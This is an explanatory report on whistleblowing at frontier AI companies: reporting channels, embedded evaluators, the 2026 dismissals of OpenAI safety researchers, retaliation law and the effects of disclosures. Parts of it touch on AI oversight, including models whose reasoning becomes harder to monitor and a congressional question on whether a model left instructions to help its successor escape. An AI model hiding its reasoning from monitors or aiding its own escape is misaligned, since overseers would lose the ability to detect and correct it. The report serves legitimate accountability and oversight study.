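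These ratings depend partly on what companies chose to disclose. Anthropic had no public policy in November 2025 and scored zero for accessibility, yet it scored 10 in several other categories, apparently because it had answered the institute's survey. The four American and British developers that answered all said their whistleblowing staff could investigate senior management and hire outside experts without approval, but nobody outside the companies has checked this. One company claimed to acknowledge every report within a week, but the institute still gave all eight companies a zero on that measure.

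Even a complete and honest policy cannot show whether managers follow it. A formally independent investigator may still need an executive's support for her next promotion, and a company that bans retaliation can still quietly stop inviting an employee to meetings after she reports a concern. AIWI mentions a separate evaluation of more than 70 companies in the Netherlands that ranked Google in the bottom three, although Google came first in the institute's list. The rankings used different criteria and compared different companies, so both could be right, but the contrast is a good reason not to choose an employer based on a 0.1 difference in score.

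### Do employees use the channels?

There is little public evidence on how well internal reporting channels work. AIWI, a whistleblower organisation, interviewed current and former employees and contractors of frontier developers and reports that a large share did not know of their company's internal reporting system or did not understand it. AIWI gives no percentage, and people who talk to a whistleblower organisation may be more distrustful than their colleagues. One interviewee said it "feels uncomfortable to inquire" about the procedures. Another expected an official report to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. According to a former insider, managers automatically learned who had attended training on the whistleblowing process, which would discourage people who needed the training from attending.

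Anthropic has informally shared some information on how much its channel is used, as part of a review with METR. It has also promised to monitor the channel and have it reviewed internally and externally, which AIWI considers the first public commitment of its kind from a frontier developer. The yearly summary that California's attorney general must publish from 2027 doesn't have to include companies' internal cases.

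A case count would be hard to interpret, because zero reports could mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody trusts the hotline. In other industries, more reports tend to be a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies, which found that companies with more reports tended to face fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. That doesn't prove that the reports prevented the fines, because well-run companies may have both better hotlines and fewer violations.

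Internal reporting also carries a risk for the employee. People who reported internally first make up 95% of the retaliation cases that the SEC has documented, according to AIWI, but only about 75% of those to whom it paid awards in 2021. If both figures described the same population, someone who reported internally first would be about six times as likely to suffer retaliation as someone who went straight to the SEC:

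(95 ÷ 75) ÷ (5 ÷ 25) ≈ 6.3

The two figures don't describe the same population, so the true ratio could be quite different. The direction of the difference makes sense, though, since a manager can only punish a report he knows about. The National Whistleblower Center advises insiders generally to avoid internal channels, particularly those run by the legal department, because a company's lawyers have to act in the company's interest. That advice suits someone with clear evidence of fraud better than a researcher with an ambiguous test result, who may need his colleagues to tell him whether it is a problem.

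### The capability case

Under a policy like OpenAI's, the company's response to the researcher's report about the model's ability to carry out a cyberattack depends largely on how he words it. If he writes that the model is dangerous, he has raised a safety concern, and Compliance will ask whether the right people made the decision with enough information. He should probably also write that the company has failed to send California a summary it owes, because that alleges a violation of law, which qualifies for an investigation.

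The channel works well when a warning has not reached the people who need it, but badly when those people are responsible for the problem. If the executives knew about the test result and decided to keep it quiet, compliance would find that the proper decision-makers had seen the evidence and made a choice, and it could close the case without anyone having broken the procedure. In 2026, two OpenAI employees warned top executives about poor monitoring, and the executives reportedly ignored them.

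The board is the last internal channel that might work. SB 53 would keep the report from any officer the researcher accuses and require the company to share it with the other directors within three months. They could ask for the test logs and hire their own expert, but they might still rely on the accused officers to explain the logs. If the model is already in daily use, it could also stay in use for up to three months before the directors see the report.

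The other weak point is that an anonymous report can still reveal who made it, even if OpenAI cannot access the report's metadata, as it states. If four people saw the test result, the report's contents narrow the search to those four, one of whom may already have complained in a meeting. Leaving out details protects the researcher, but OpenAI warns that it may be unable to investigate a report that is too vague. He could ask for a review of all the recent cyber tests instead of naming his own, which would somewhat increase the number of people who could have made the report.

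Staying anonymous can also hurt an employee later, because the company can answer a retaliation claim by saying it never knew who wrote the report. AIWI therefore recommends seeing an independent lawyer before raising anything serious. Its Third Opinion service lets insiders put questions to outside experts anonymously, without revealing confidential information.

### Evaluators inside the company

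In the autumn of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began letting outside evaluators work inside their companies. These "embedded evaluators" are there to examine models and safety practices. Taking complaints is not part of their role, but they give employees someone to talk to who does not report to the chief executive.

Anthropic's first embedded evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic pays for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess, a standard Faculty would not meet.

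METR's October arrangement with Anthropic is much stronger. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, as reported in UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks. It has given up the right to block METR's publications and can request redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of a model's architecture. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a redaction. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers still need its permission to publish.

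OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may redact confidential information from Apollo's reports, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. The terms are stricter for what employees say, which Apollo can publish only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but concludes that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Sam Altman pledged in September.

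The rule on confirmation could expose a source. If the researcher told Apollo about the cyberattack test and Apollo asked OpenAI to confirm it, OpenAI would learn that one of a handful of people had talked. It would be safer for him to say which model to test and how. An evaluator with access to that model could then repeat the test and publish its own result without relying on his account or OpenAI's confirmation.

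Staff may not feel free to talk even when they have permission. Reuters reported in October that one measure under discussion was to have the developers' employees observe embedded teams, to stop the teams from taking secrets to rivals. An employee is unlikely to accuse his managers in front of such an observer, and messages to METR over Anthropic's own systems may not be private either. OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers that month probably made staff more reluctant to talk, since two of the three attribute their dismissal to their contact with evaluators. One of them, Mikita Balesni, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their phones, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes his account.

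The company's permission doesn't make a conversation with an evaluator a protected disclosure, so the researcher would be safer sending the same concern to the attorney general too.

The teams are also small. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," said Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs, in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, which makes tips more valuable because an employee can tell the team which documents to read. But OpenAI's first assessments concentrate on alignment and on safeguards for models in training and internal use. The researcher's warning would be close to that subject, but the data engineer's list of sources and the cluster engineer's missing hall would probably fall outside it. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI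 have so far only signed a voluntary White House accord on outside auditors, so employees there may have no embedded team to tell.

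## What happens to employees who disclose?

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company accuses them of mishandling sensitive information. The researchers say their work included talking to outside safety organisations and that they never gave outsiders anything confidential. If that is true, they made no unauthorised disclosure, and it is debatable whether they are "whistleblowers". Both sides have commented publicly, but outsiders still can't tell why OpenAI dismissed them.

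### From a proposal to a leak inquiry

In 2025, before joining OpenAI, Balesni and Korbak led a paper arguing that developers should preserve researchers' ability to catch misbehaviour by reading models' written reasoning. Their co-authors included Wang and leaders from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. A Wall Street Journal investigation, republished by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, reports that in the summer of 2026 some AI workers were discussing new designs that could reason for longer while writing down less of their reasoning.

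Ryan Greenblatt, then Redwood Research's chief scientist, wrote a proposal that asked companies not to adopt such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose members included the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal, which he says he discussed with a board member and a senior executive. He says OpenAI authorised him to discuss it with Greenblatt, and that he removed company secrets before sharing it.

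Korbak also had a work reason to talk to Greenblatt. OpenAI had put Korbak on the team working with METR on the Hugging Face investigation, and METR had contracted Greenblatt to help analyse the agents' logs. Korbak says the two communicated through OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

On 1 September the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Astra, used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. Pachocki called the reporting "confused". Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) made some of the terminology public in a letter dated 9 September, asking OpenAI how "opaque recurrence" and "recurrent depth" in Astra would affect oversight of its agents.

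Within weeks of the article, an OpenAI official told staff that the company was investigating the leak. Security officers called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the officers named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see their Signal chats with him. Some of the three had set those chats to delete messages automatically. About a week later, OpenAI summoned the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and fired them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the firings to 1 October.

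### Conflicting explanations

The three say OpenAI gave them different reasons. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that he was told verbally that the problem was how he had communicated with METR. He wrote that nobody told him what he had said wrong or when, and that "talking to METR was my job". He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

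Balesni says he was told in his exit call that he had talked too much to outside safety organisations, which he took as an accusation of leaking intellectual property. He denies leaking any and calls the dismissal "pretextual", according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He and Korbak both say OpenAI's leaders also cited the disappearing messages.

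Wang says OpenAI dismissed her for repeatedly accessing an executive's email. She says she had asked the company nearly a year earlier to remove her access, opened a sensitive message by mistake in September, and reported it immediately. An OpenAI spokeswoman later told the Wall Street Journal that the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what the company objected to.

On 8 October the three fired researchers published a letter to OpenAI's board members and safety committees. They wrote that they had acted "within the working norms of the time" and denied being The Information's source, as Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports. They urged OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside evaluators, to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, and to let its researchers talk freely with outside researchers. Scripps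 News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* reports Balesni's view that OpenAI fired them for putting safety above its short-term corporate interests.

OpenAI's research leaders replied the next day in a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*. They said the investigation had uncovered a breach of trust "beyond what's outlined in the letter", but did not describe it because the company generally keeps employment matters private. They also said OpenAI had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* reports that the company later cited a "pattern of misconduct", again without details. OpenAI told the Wall Street Journal that it had not approved the use of Signal,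 but this was not the only reason for the dismissals.

### Inquiries and lawsuits since October

Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, reports that 20 House Democrats wrote to Sam Altman on 29 October about the dismissal of three people they called "apparent whistleblowers". They asked for answers by 13 November on what the three had shared, with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to oversight bodies. OpenAI does not appear to have answered publicly, and individual members of Congress cannot compel it to.

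Koch and two co-authors point out that OpenAI dismissed the researchers two days after its president signed the White House accord on outside auditors. The timing is embarrassing for OpenAI but is weak evidence of its motive, since the leak inquiry was already under way.

On 16 November, California's attorney general sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, according to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI says the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The suit relies on state laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances, so a court could decide it without considering why OpenAI dismissed anyone. But the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* blames the attack partly on OpenAI's internal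 culture, which could make the company's treatment of worried employees relevant. Two of the three researchers helped investigate the attack, so lawyers may want their testimony.

None of the three appears to have sued OpenAI by December. They normally have three years to bring a claim under section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law.

The three employees had feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to stop working with METR. OpenAI signed a new agreement with METR in November, but Zvi Mowshowitz reports that all three regard the terms as a retreat from Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. METR's first assessment covers less than it had proposed, and none of the four evaluators gets access to OpenAI's Slack.

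Nobody has publicly established who told The Information about Astra, whether any of the three researchers passed on confidential information, which written rule they broke, or whether their campaigning influenced the decision. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters. The deleted messages might have cleared the researchers or incriminated them. OpenAI also questioned other employees, and no other dismissals from the inquiry have become public, so it may have found something specific about these three. Outsiders can't tell whether it found a serious leak or little more than a setting in a messaging app.

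### Earlier dismissals at OpenAI

In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov for allegedly leaking information. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* notes that it was unclear what they had allegedly leaked. Both had worked on the superalignment team, which studied how to control AI systems much more capable than people. Izmailov does not appear to have given his account publicly.

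Aschenbrenner says he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He also says human resources had formally warned him for giving board members his memo about Chinese espionage. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #8* relays Aschenbrenner's account of the interviews before his dismissal, in which the company asked at length about his views on safety, his team's loyalty, and what he had done when the board briefly removed Altman in November 2023. Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent* notes that he appeared not to have signed the letter demanding Altman's return, which 95% of staff signed. OpenAI told the New York Times that the concerns he raised did not lead to his departure.

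Aschenbrenner and Balesni each acknowledge sharing a document with outside researchers and say it contained no secrets. Both disputes are partly about what counts as leaking rather than ordinary scientific exchange, and OpenAI has published no evidence that would let an outsider judge either case.

OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026. She had opposed the planned release of AI erotica on ChatGPT, according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. OpenAI said it dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague because of his sex, an allegation she called "absolutely false". No court appears to have examined the case.

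These disputes are weak evidence of a pattern. OpenAI employs thousands of people and presumably dismisses some every month, and the public hears mainly about those who had been arguing with the company.

### Why retaliation is hard to prove

An employer can have two motives at once. OpenAI's managers may have really suspected the three of leaking and also been tired of their criticism.

Even a neutral search for a leaker would tend to focus on employees who raise safety concerns. Suppose that 30 of a company's 3,000 employees regularly talk to outside safety researchers, and that the same 30 raise most of the safety concerns. If a secret seems to have leaked through those contacts, investigators will start with the 30, and anyone dismissed from that group will be a safety advocate, whatever the motive. An employee who claims retaliation therefore needs further evidence, such as a manager's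 angry message or proof that colleagues did the same thing and kept their jobs.

The company holds most of that evidence. It runs the investigation, decides who sees the findings, and can give its reasons verbally, as Korbak says OpenAI did. An employee who doesn't know what she is accused of cannot rebut it. Her best chance of seeing the investigation file is to sue and demand it in discovery.

Broad information policies give a company a lawful reason to cite when it fires an employee who disclosed. If many employees use an unapproved messaging app, managers can enforce the rule only against the people they want to fire. Korbak says disappearing messages are a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley. If he is right, a court might ask why OpenAI objected to his use of them.

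Employees can also break a rule because they expect retaliation. Suppose the researcher in the capability case tells his manager that the company must give California a summary of its risks, and then sends the test log to his private email in case he needs proof. A month later the company dismisses him for the email. If he shows that his report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove under section 1102.5 that it would have dismissed him anyway. The company might well succeed if it has dismissed others for sending files home.

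That rule helps only someone who made a protected report. Showing that they made one could be the hardest step for Korbak, Balesni and Wang. Someone who warns that a new design would make models harder to monitor isn't necessarily alleging a violation of law. SB 53 protects safety staff who report a specific and substantial danger to a manager, but a court would have to accept that a proposal about future designs was such a report. Conversations with METR aren't protected reports under either law.

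Few employees won cases under the federal Sarbanes-Oxley Act in its early years. *Unfulfilled Expectations* (2007), by the law professor Richard Moberly, covers more than 700 decisions from the law's first three years. Employees won 3.6% of the cases that the Labor Department's investigators decided and 6.5% of those that went to a hearing. Many lost before anyone weighed the employer's motive, because the law did not cover them or they had missed its deadline. The figures leave out settlements, in which employees may have done better.

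### The costs to the employee

More than half of the well-known whistleblowers that Beri and Baker studied suffered retaliation. There are no comparable figures for AI companies, so the table combines studies of other industries with individual stories.

| Cost | Evidence | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | Dyck, Morse and Zingales found that 82% of the named employees who exposed corporate fraud said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. | Study of large American companies |
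| Equity | Jacob Coxon left Anthropic two months before his first shares vested. Aschenbrenner told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that close to $1 million in equity depended on an exit agreement he refused to sign. | Anecdotes |
| Legal fees | The lawyer Lawrence Lessig represented the Right to Warn group for free. Under SB 53 an employee can recover fees only by winning. | Anecdote and legal rule |
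| Immigration status | A foreign employee on an H-1B visa who loses her job normally has up to 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the United States. | Legal rule; no public case from an AI company appears to exist |
| References | OpenAI publicly accused the three researchers of a "significant breach of trust", which any future employer can read. | Anecdote; its effect on their careers is unknown |
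| Health | Half of the 26 people who sued drug companies in the study by Kesselheim and colleagues reported stress-related health problems. | Small study of another industry |

Some of these harms make others worse. A dismissed worker on an H-1B visa may have 60 days to find a new sponsor, while the Labor Department has 180 days to decide a Sarbanes-Oxley complaint before the employee can go to court. She may therefore have to leave the country before anyone has ruled on her case.

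Coxon's loss was not retaliation, because he chose to resign. But an employee deciding whether to speak has to count it all the same.

### New jobs

Several well-known critics found work quickly. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's superalignment team, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". He joined Anthropic the same month. Aschenbrenner founded an investment firm that managed more than $1.5 billion by 2025. Izmailov later worked at Anthropic and New York University, and Kokotajlo leads the AI Futures Project. METR has hired Greenblatt, whom OpenAI's investigators reportedly suspected.

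Evan Hubinger of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind publicly backed Coxon's warning without leaving their jobs, and neither company is known to have punished them. They were giving opinions, though, and revealed nothing about their employers' unreleased work.

These people had rare skills, public reputations and, in most cases, friends at rival organisations. The engineer in the cluster case would probably find it harder to get a similar job, since the companies that run large data centres may prefer someone who hasn't reported an employer. The outsourced workers in Nairobi were in a much weaker position, and lost their jobs soon after some of them described the footage from Meta's glasses. Critics who never found comparable work are less likely to appear in the news, so news coverage makes speaking out look safer than it is.

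### Searches for leakers and their effect on colleagues

Companies investigating a leak usually first check who had access to the material, then interview those people. They may also search work accounts and devices. In February 2025 Meta said it had dismissed about 20 employees for sharing confidential information outside the company, though none of those leaks is known to have concerned safety.

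OpenAI asked to see personal phones, which went further than searching its own systems. California generally forbids employers to ask for an employee's personal messages, but makes an exception for messages the employer reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation. An investigation of a leak to the press could therefore also uncover messages to a lawyer or regulator, which the law may protect.

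Nobody has measured how the October dismissals affected other employees' willingness to speak. Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to outsiders or raise safety concerns, and Wang worries that they won't tell auditors what is really going on. Both have an interest in portraying their dismissal as harmful, but they also know the colleagues they describe. Some of the reluctance may predate the dismissals. In Fortune (2024), Kokotajlo described a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI, and linked it to the growing influence of the company's communications and lobbying teams.

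Some employees still talk to reporters. In late November, eight weeks after the dismissals, Axios published its report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. It is unclear how many of its sources worked at OpenAI or when they spoke.

The dismissals could lead to more leaks. An employee who believes that talking openly with an evaluator might get her fired has less reason to choose the evaluator over a reporter who will keep her name secret. Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on how staff may talk to auditors. Such rules would also help OpenAI, because it could then show which rule an employee had broken.

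## What do disclosures change, and what harm can they do?

In the known cases of employee disclosure about AI, companies have sometimes dropped an embarrassing rule or project within weeks. Penalties for companies have been rare, and no company is known to have retrained a model because an insider revealed where its data came from.

### What followed each disclosure

"None known" in the table means there appears to be no public record. Regulators often keep inquiries confidential, so some of these entries may be wrong.

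| Disclosure | Company's first response | Investigation | Later change in law or practice | Evidence that the disclosure caused it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's part in Project Maven, 2018 | Defended the work | None known | Google let the contract lapse and pledged not to build AI weapons; it dropped the pledge in 2025 | **Strong.** Google gave way within three months, during a staff revolt. |
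| Dragonfly, 2018 | Called it exploratory | Questions in Congress | Google ended the project | **Fairly strong.** Staff and politicians objected only once they knew. |
| Project Nightingale, 2019 | Said it was lawful | Federal health department | None known | **Strong for the investigation.** It opened within days. |
| OpenAI's YouTube transcripts, 2024 | Neither confirmed nor denied them | None known | None known | – |
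| OpenAI's exit agreements, 2024 | Apologised | Complaint to the SEC, with no public result | OpenAI dropped the terms | **Very strong.** It took six days. |
| GPT-4 tests in India, 2024 | Microsoft denied them, then confirmed them | None known | California's governor vetoed the bill that the two researchers supported; SB 53 followed in 2025 | **Weak.** Many other people campaigned for a law. |
| Runway's list of videos, 2024 | No known concession | None known | None known | – |
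| Nvidia's video collection, 2024 | Said it was lawful | A private lawsuit | None known | **Strong for the lawsuit.** |
| Suchir Balaji on copyright, 2024 | Said its training was fair use | None known | None known | – |
| Footage from Meta's glasses, 2026 | Acknowledged that people review it | British and Kenyan regulators; a US class action | Meta ended its contract with Sama | **Strong for the inquiries, disputed for the contract.** |
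| Meta's keystroke data, 2026 | Confirmed the exposure | None known | Meta paused the programme | **Fairly strong**, though staff had also complained internally. |
| Astra's hidden reasoning, 2026 | Called the report "confused" | A leak inquiry; questions from a senator | OpenAI dismissed three researchers | **Strong for the leak inquiry, disputed for the dismissals.** |
| Jacob Coxon's warning, 2026 | Anthropic said it had always acknowledged the dangers | A New York City Council hearing | Heads of AI companies endorsed slower development | **Weak.** Other events pushed the same way. |
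| Ignored e-mails about OpenAI's monitoring, 2026 | Said it had fixed most faults | METR examined the same weakness | OpenAI changed its monitoring | **Weak.** The Hugging Face attack forced the issue. |
| Fears about unreleased models, 2026 | Neither company denied the account | None known | None known | – |

The clearest changes required the companies to give up little. OpenAI could drop a ban on criticism without changing a model, and Google could do without one military contract. Companies that had already collected valuable data mostly defended themselves and kept it.

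A disclosure doesn't necessarily cause what happens after it. On 30 November, six days after Axios published employees' fears about unreleased models, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company would delay pre-training a new model by at least six weeks, according to The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But Anthropic had already told Mills about a delay to pre-training when it answered her questions for the Axios article. If both statements are about the same model, the article can't have caused the delay. Politicians did respond to the article. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* quotes Senator Brian Schatz calling it "absolutely indefensible" to wait until next year to act, but reports no formal step by Congress.

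It is also hard to tell how much Coxon's resignation changed. He resigned days after METR published its findings on the Hugging Face attack, which he described as a shocking moment for him, according to Hindustan Times. Amodei and Sam Altman endorsed the idea of "pacing" AI research after he resigned, but they had presumably also read METR's report, and their companies had just had serious security failures. His resignation may have brought forward endorsements that the attack had already made likely.

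The podcast host Rob Wiblin is more confident about speaking out. He argues that staff objections and press exposure have achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, because many people inside AI companies want to do the right thing and the companies fear losing talent. One of his examples is a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had circulated privately. After the draft leaked and drew heavy criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrode state laws. Wiblin's main objection was that the bill would not let states halt a dangerous model, and the revision apparently didn't change that. It isn't known whether an employee leaked the draft.

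Wiblin's explanation fits Maven well, because thousands of Google staff protested, but it fits Nvidia's video collection badly, because there was no comparable revolt when the messages came out.

### Evidence from fraud cases

Researchers know much more about insider reports of fraud, where courts and agencies record the outcomes.

*Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions* (Call, Martin, Sharp and Wilde, 2018) matched government records of employees' allegations with federal cases against companies that had misreported their finances. When a whistleblower was involved, penalties were higher, executives' prison sentences were longer, and regulators began proceedings sooner. An earlier version of the study estimated the difference at about $90 million in penalties for the company and about two years in prison for executives. The study adjusted for differences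 between the cases, but employees may be more likely to report blatant frauds, which would have drawn heavy penalties anyway.

In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined whether such reports stop the conduct. He studied lawsuits that insiders had brought over false bills to Medicare, the American health programme for older people, and compared spending on the treatments in those lawsuits with spending on similar treatments that were not involved. Settlements of $1.9 billion were followed by savings of nearly $19 billion. Most of the savings came from curbing one scheme, in which hospitals inflated their charges to collect extra payments. Medicare also tightened its payment rules for that scheme, so fear of lawsuits doesn't account for all of the savings.

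Deterrence is harder to measure because nobody can count the frauds that companies decided against. *Did the Dodd–Frank Whistleblower Provision Deter Accounting Fraud?* (Berger and Lee, 2022) compares two groups of companies. The first group was already exposed to whistleblower lawsuits under state laws because state pension funds owned their shares, so the federal rewards introduced in 2010 changed less for them. Among the other companies, the estimated likelihood of accounting fraud fell by 12% to 22% relative to the first group.

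It is less clear how much sooner wrongdoing ends when someone reports it. Beri and Baker could date the end of ongoing wrongdoing in 19 of their 30 cases. The median duration was three years and the average about seven, with two cases lasting 26 and 38 years. They had no similar cases without a whistleblower, so nobody can tell whether three years is short. At least two thirds of the organisations had been the subject of whistleblowing before, and at least 53% were again afterwards. This is weak evidence that exposure didn't reform them, because most had more than 10,000 employees, and an organisation that large will probably produce several whistleblowers over the decades even if it improves.

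The three fraud studies cover illegal conduct that could lead to large payments. Their findings apply reasonably well to an AI company that deceives investors or a government customer. They apply less well to a breach of SB 53, because the $1 million limit on each penalty leaves little room for a whistleblower to increase it. A company that lawfully hides a cluster or a dangerous test result faces no penalty, so a disclosure works only if it persuades staff, customers, investors or legislators to put pressure on the company. The closest evidence for that is the table of AI cases, a small collection of anecdotes that does not measure the effect of disclosure.

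### Secrets that help rivals and attackers

A disclosure about safety can also reveal how to build a better model. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique hides some of a model's reasoning, which people who worry about monitoring need to know. It also reported that the technique improves performance, which can save a rival lab months of expensive experiments. After the article came out, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said he was worried about starting an industry-wide race to build models that nobody can monitor. There is no public evidence that a competitor or a foreign state copied the technique because of the article.

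Employees can best limit this harm by describing the effect to the public and giving the method only to someone who must keep it secret. The public can debate the issue knowing only that researchers can read much less of this model's reasoning. An official channel for the details may already exist. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) notes that Pachocki had co-written a paper asking developers to report how well people can monitor their models. Under the EU's code of practice, developers file that kind of report with the AI Office.

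If an employee publicly reveals that an AI model has a dangerous capability, criminals may try to reproduce it before anyone has prepared a defence. Even without instructions, they learn that the attempt is worth making. No employee's disclosure about an AI model is known to have led to an attack, though the link would be hard to trace. Security researchers have long reduced this risk by reporting a weakness to the people who can fix it before telling the public.

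Anthropic did something similar in November 2026, when unreleased Claude models found a new theoretical attack on lattice-based cryptography, a type of encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Before publishing, the company showed its findings to several members of an independent group of 21 researchers, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic's AI finds a theoretical way to attack quantum-resistant encryption* (2026). These reviewers agreed that the attack did not threaten systems in use, because the number of quantum operations needed would have at least 302 digits. Anthropic also shared the findings with the US government.

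### False alarms

The same episode caused a scare before Anthropic had published anything. On a Sunday, one of its security engineers posted a link to the review group's website on X, and readers began to speculate about a breakthrough. He replied that the group was independent and that his post was not an announcement. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson had already written that a major result was coming but would not endanger existing systems. Reuters then reported that Anthropic was planning an announcement. Some experts told CNN that the lack of information had caused undue panic online and in boardrooms. The papers came out on Monday, and *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* (Otto, 2026) explained that the work only slightly weakened the mathematics behind two encryption standards.

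The engineer's post shows how little information it takes to alarm people when an AI company's research is secret. He was not whistleblowing, and he probably didn't leak anything by linking to a public website. This scare lasted about a day because Anthropic was ready to publish, but a false alarm could last for months if a company refuses to comment.

Compartments make such mistakes more likely. Suppose 100 engineers each find a hall missing from their company's list of sites, and 90 of the cases have an innocent reason, such as a customer renting the hall. If all the engineers go to the press, readers will see nine false accusations for every true one. If they go to a regulator who clears 80 of the 90 by asking for the lease, 20 cases remain, half of them real. The proportions are invented, but they show why somebody should check a claim against the company's records before it becomes public.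 An employee can help by separating what she saw from what she infers, and a confidential advice service could point out innocent explanations she hasn't thought of.

### Colleagues and compartments

A company that doesn't know who made a disclosure may suspect everyone who could have, and question many people who did nothing wrong. The largest harm that a disclosure may have done to colleagues followed the reports about Meta's glasses. If Meta ended its contract with Sama because of the disclosure, more than a thousand people who hadn't disclosed anything lost their jobs.

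Leaked files can also expose junior staff who were following instructions. Runway's spreadsheet contained employees' names, although who ordered the collection presumably mattered more than who ran the searches. Whoever publishes such a file can black out the names, but outsourced workers are harder to protect. The EU's Whistleblower Directive sensibly treats ending a supplier's contract as a possible form of retaliation, but this rule would be difficult to enforce on behalf of workers in Nairobi.

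After a leak, a company can give fewer people access to each project, so fewer employees will notice the next problem. This is the harm most likely to outlast the news story. But leaks are only one reason to restrict access. UA.News' *OpenAI employees warned of security gaps for years* reports that OpenAI has strengthened its protection against insiders as well as criminals and foreign states, and is preparing further measures. The staff who complained about open access to the company's code were probably right, but fixing the problem will also make it harder for employees to see what other teams are doing.

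A company can guard against spies and still keep its safety staff informed. It could restrict model weights and training methods to a small group while letting safety staff in other teams see test results, incident reports and what the company has told regulators. A regulator could require this, and embedded evaluators could check that the company complies. Companies do not seem to have tried this systematically, so there is no evidence yet on how well it works.

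### Regulator or press?

| | Confidential report to a regulator | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Usually months or years | Days or weeks, once a journalist has checked the story |
| Accuracy | Potentially high, because many regulators can demand records and question the company | Depends on the sources and on what the company chooses to answer |
| Protection of secrets | Good if the office is secure | Poor, because rivals and attackers can read it too |
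| Chance of action | Good if the law gives the office power and it has enough staff | Good if the company is embarrassed or staff revolt; nobody has to respond |

A regulator's main advantage is that it can make the company answer, which the public and most politicians often can't do. In August 2026 House Democrats sent OpenAI 23 questions, including whether a model had left instructions to help its successor escape. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) explains that only the Speaker, a Republican, could arrange for the chief executives to testify under oath. According to Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Responds to OpenAI, Anthropic, Demands Greater Transparency About Major Security Lapses* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic gave some but not all of the information the members had requested. Constantin reports that the 20 House Democrats who wrote to OpenAI about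 the dismissals in October also asked it to keep its latest models paused until there was independent oversight. They had no way to compel that either. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) concludes that, for now, AI labs alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

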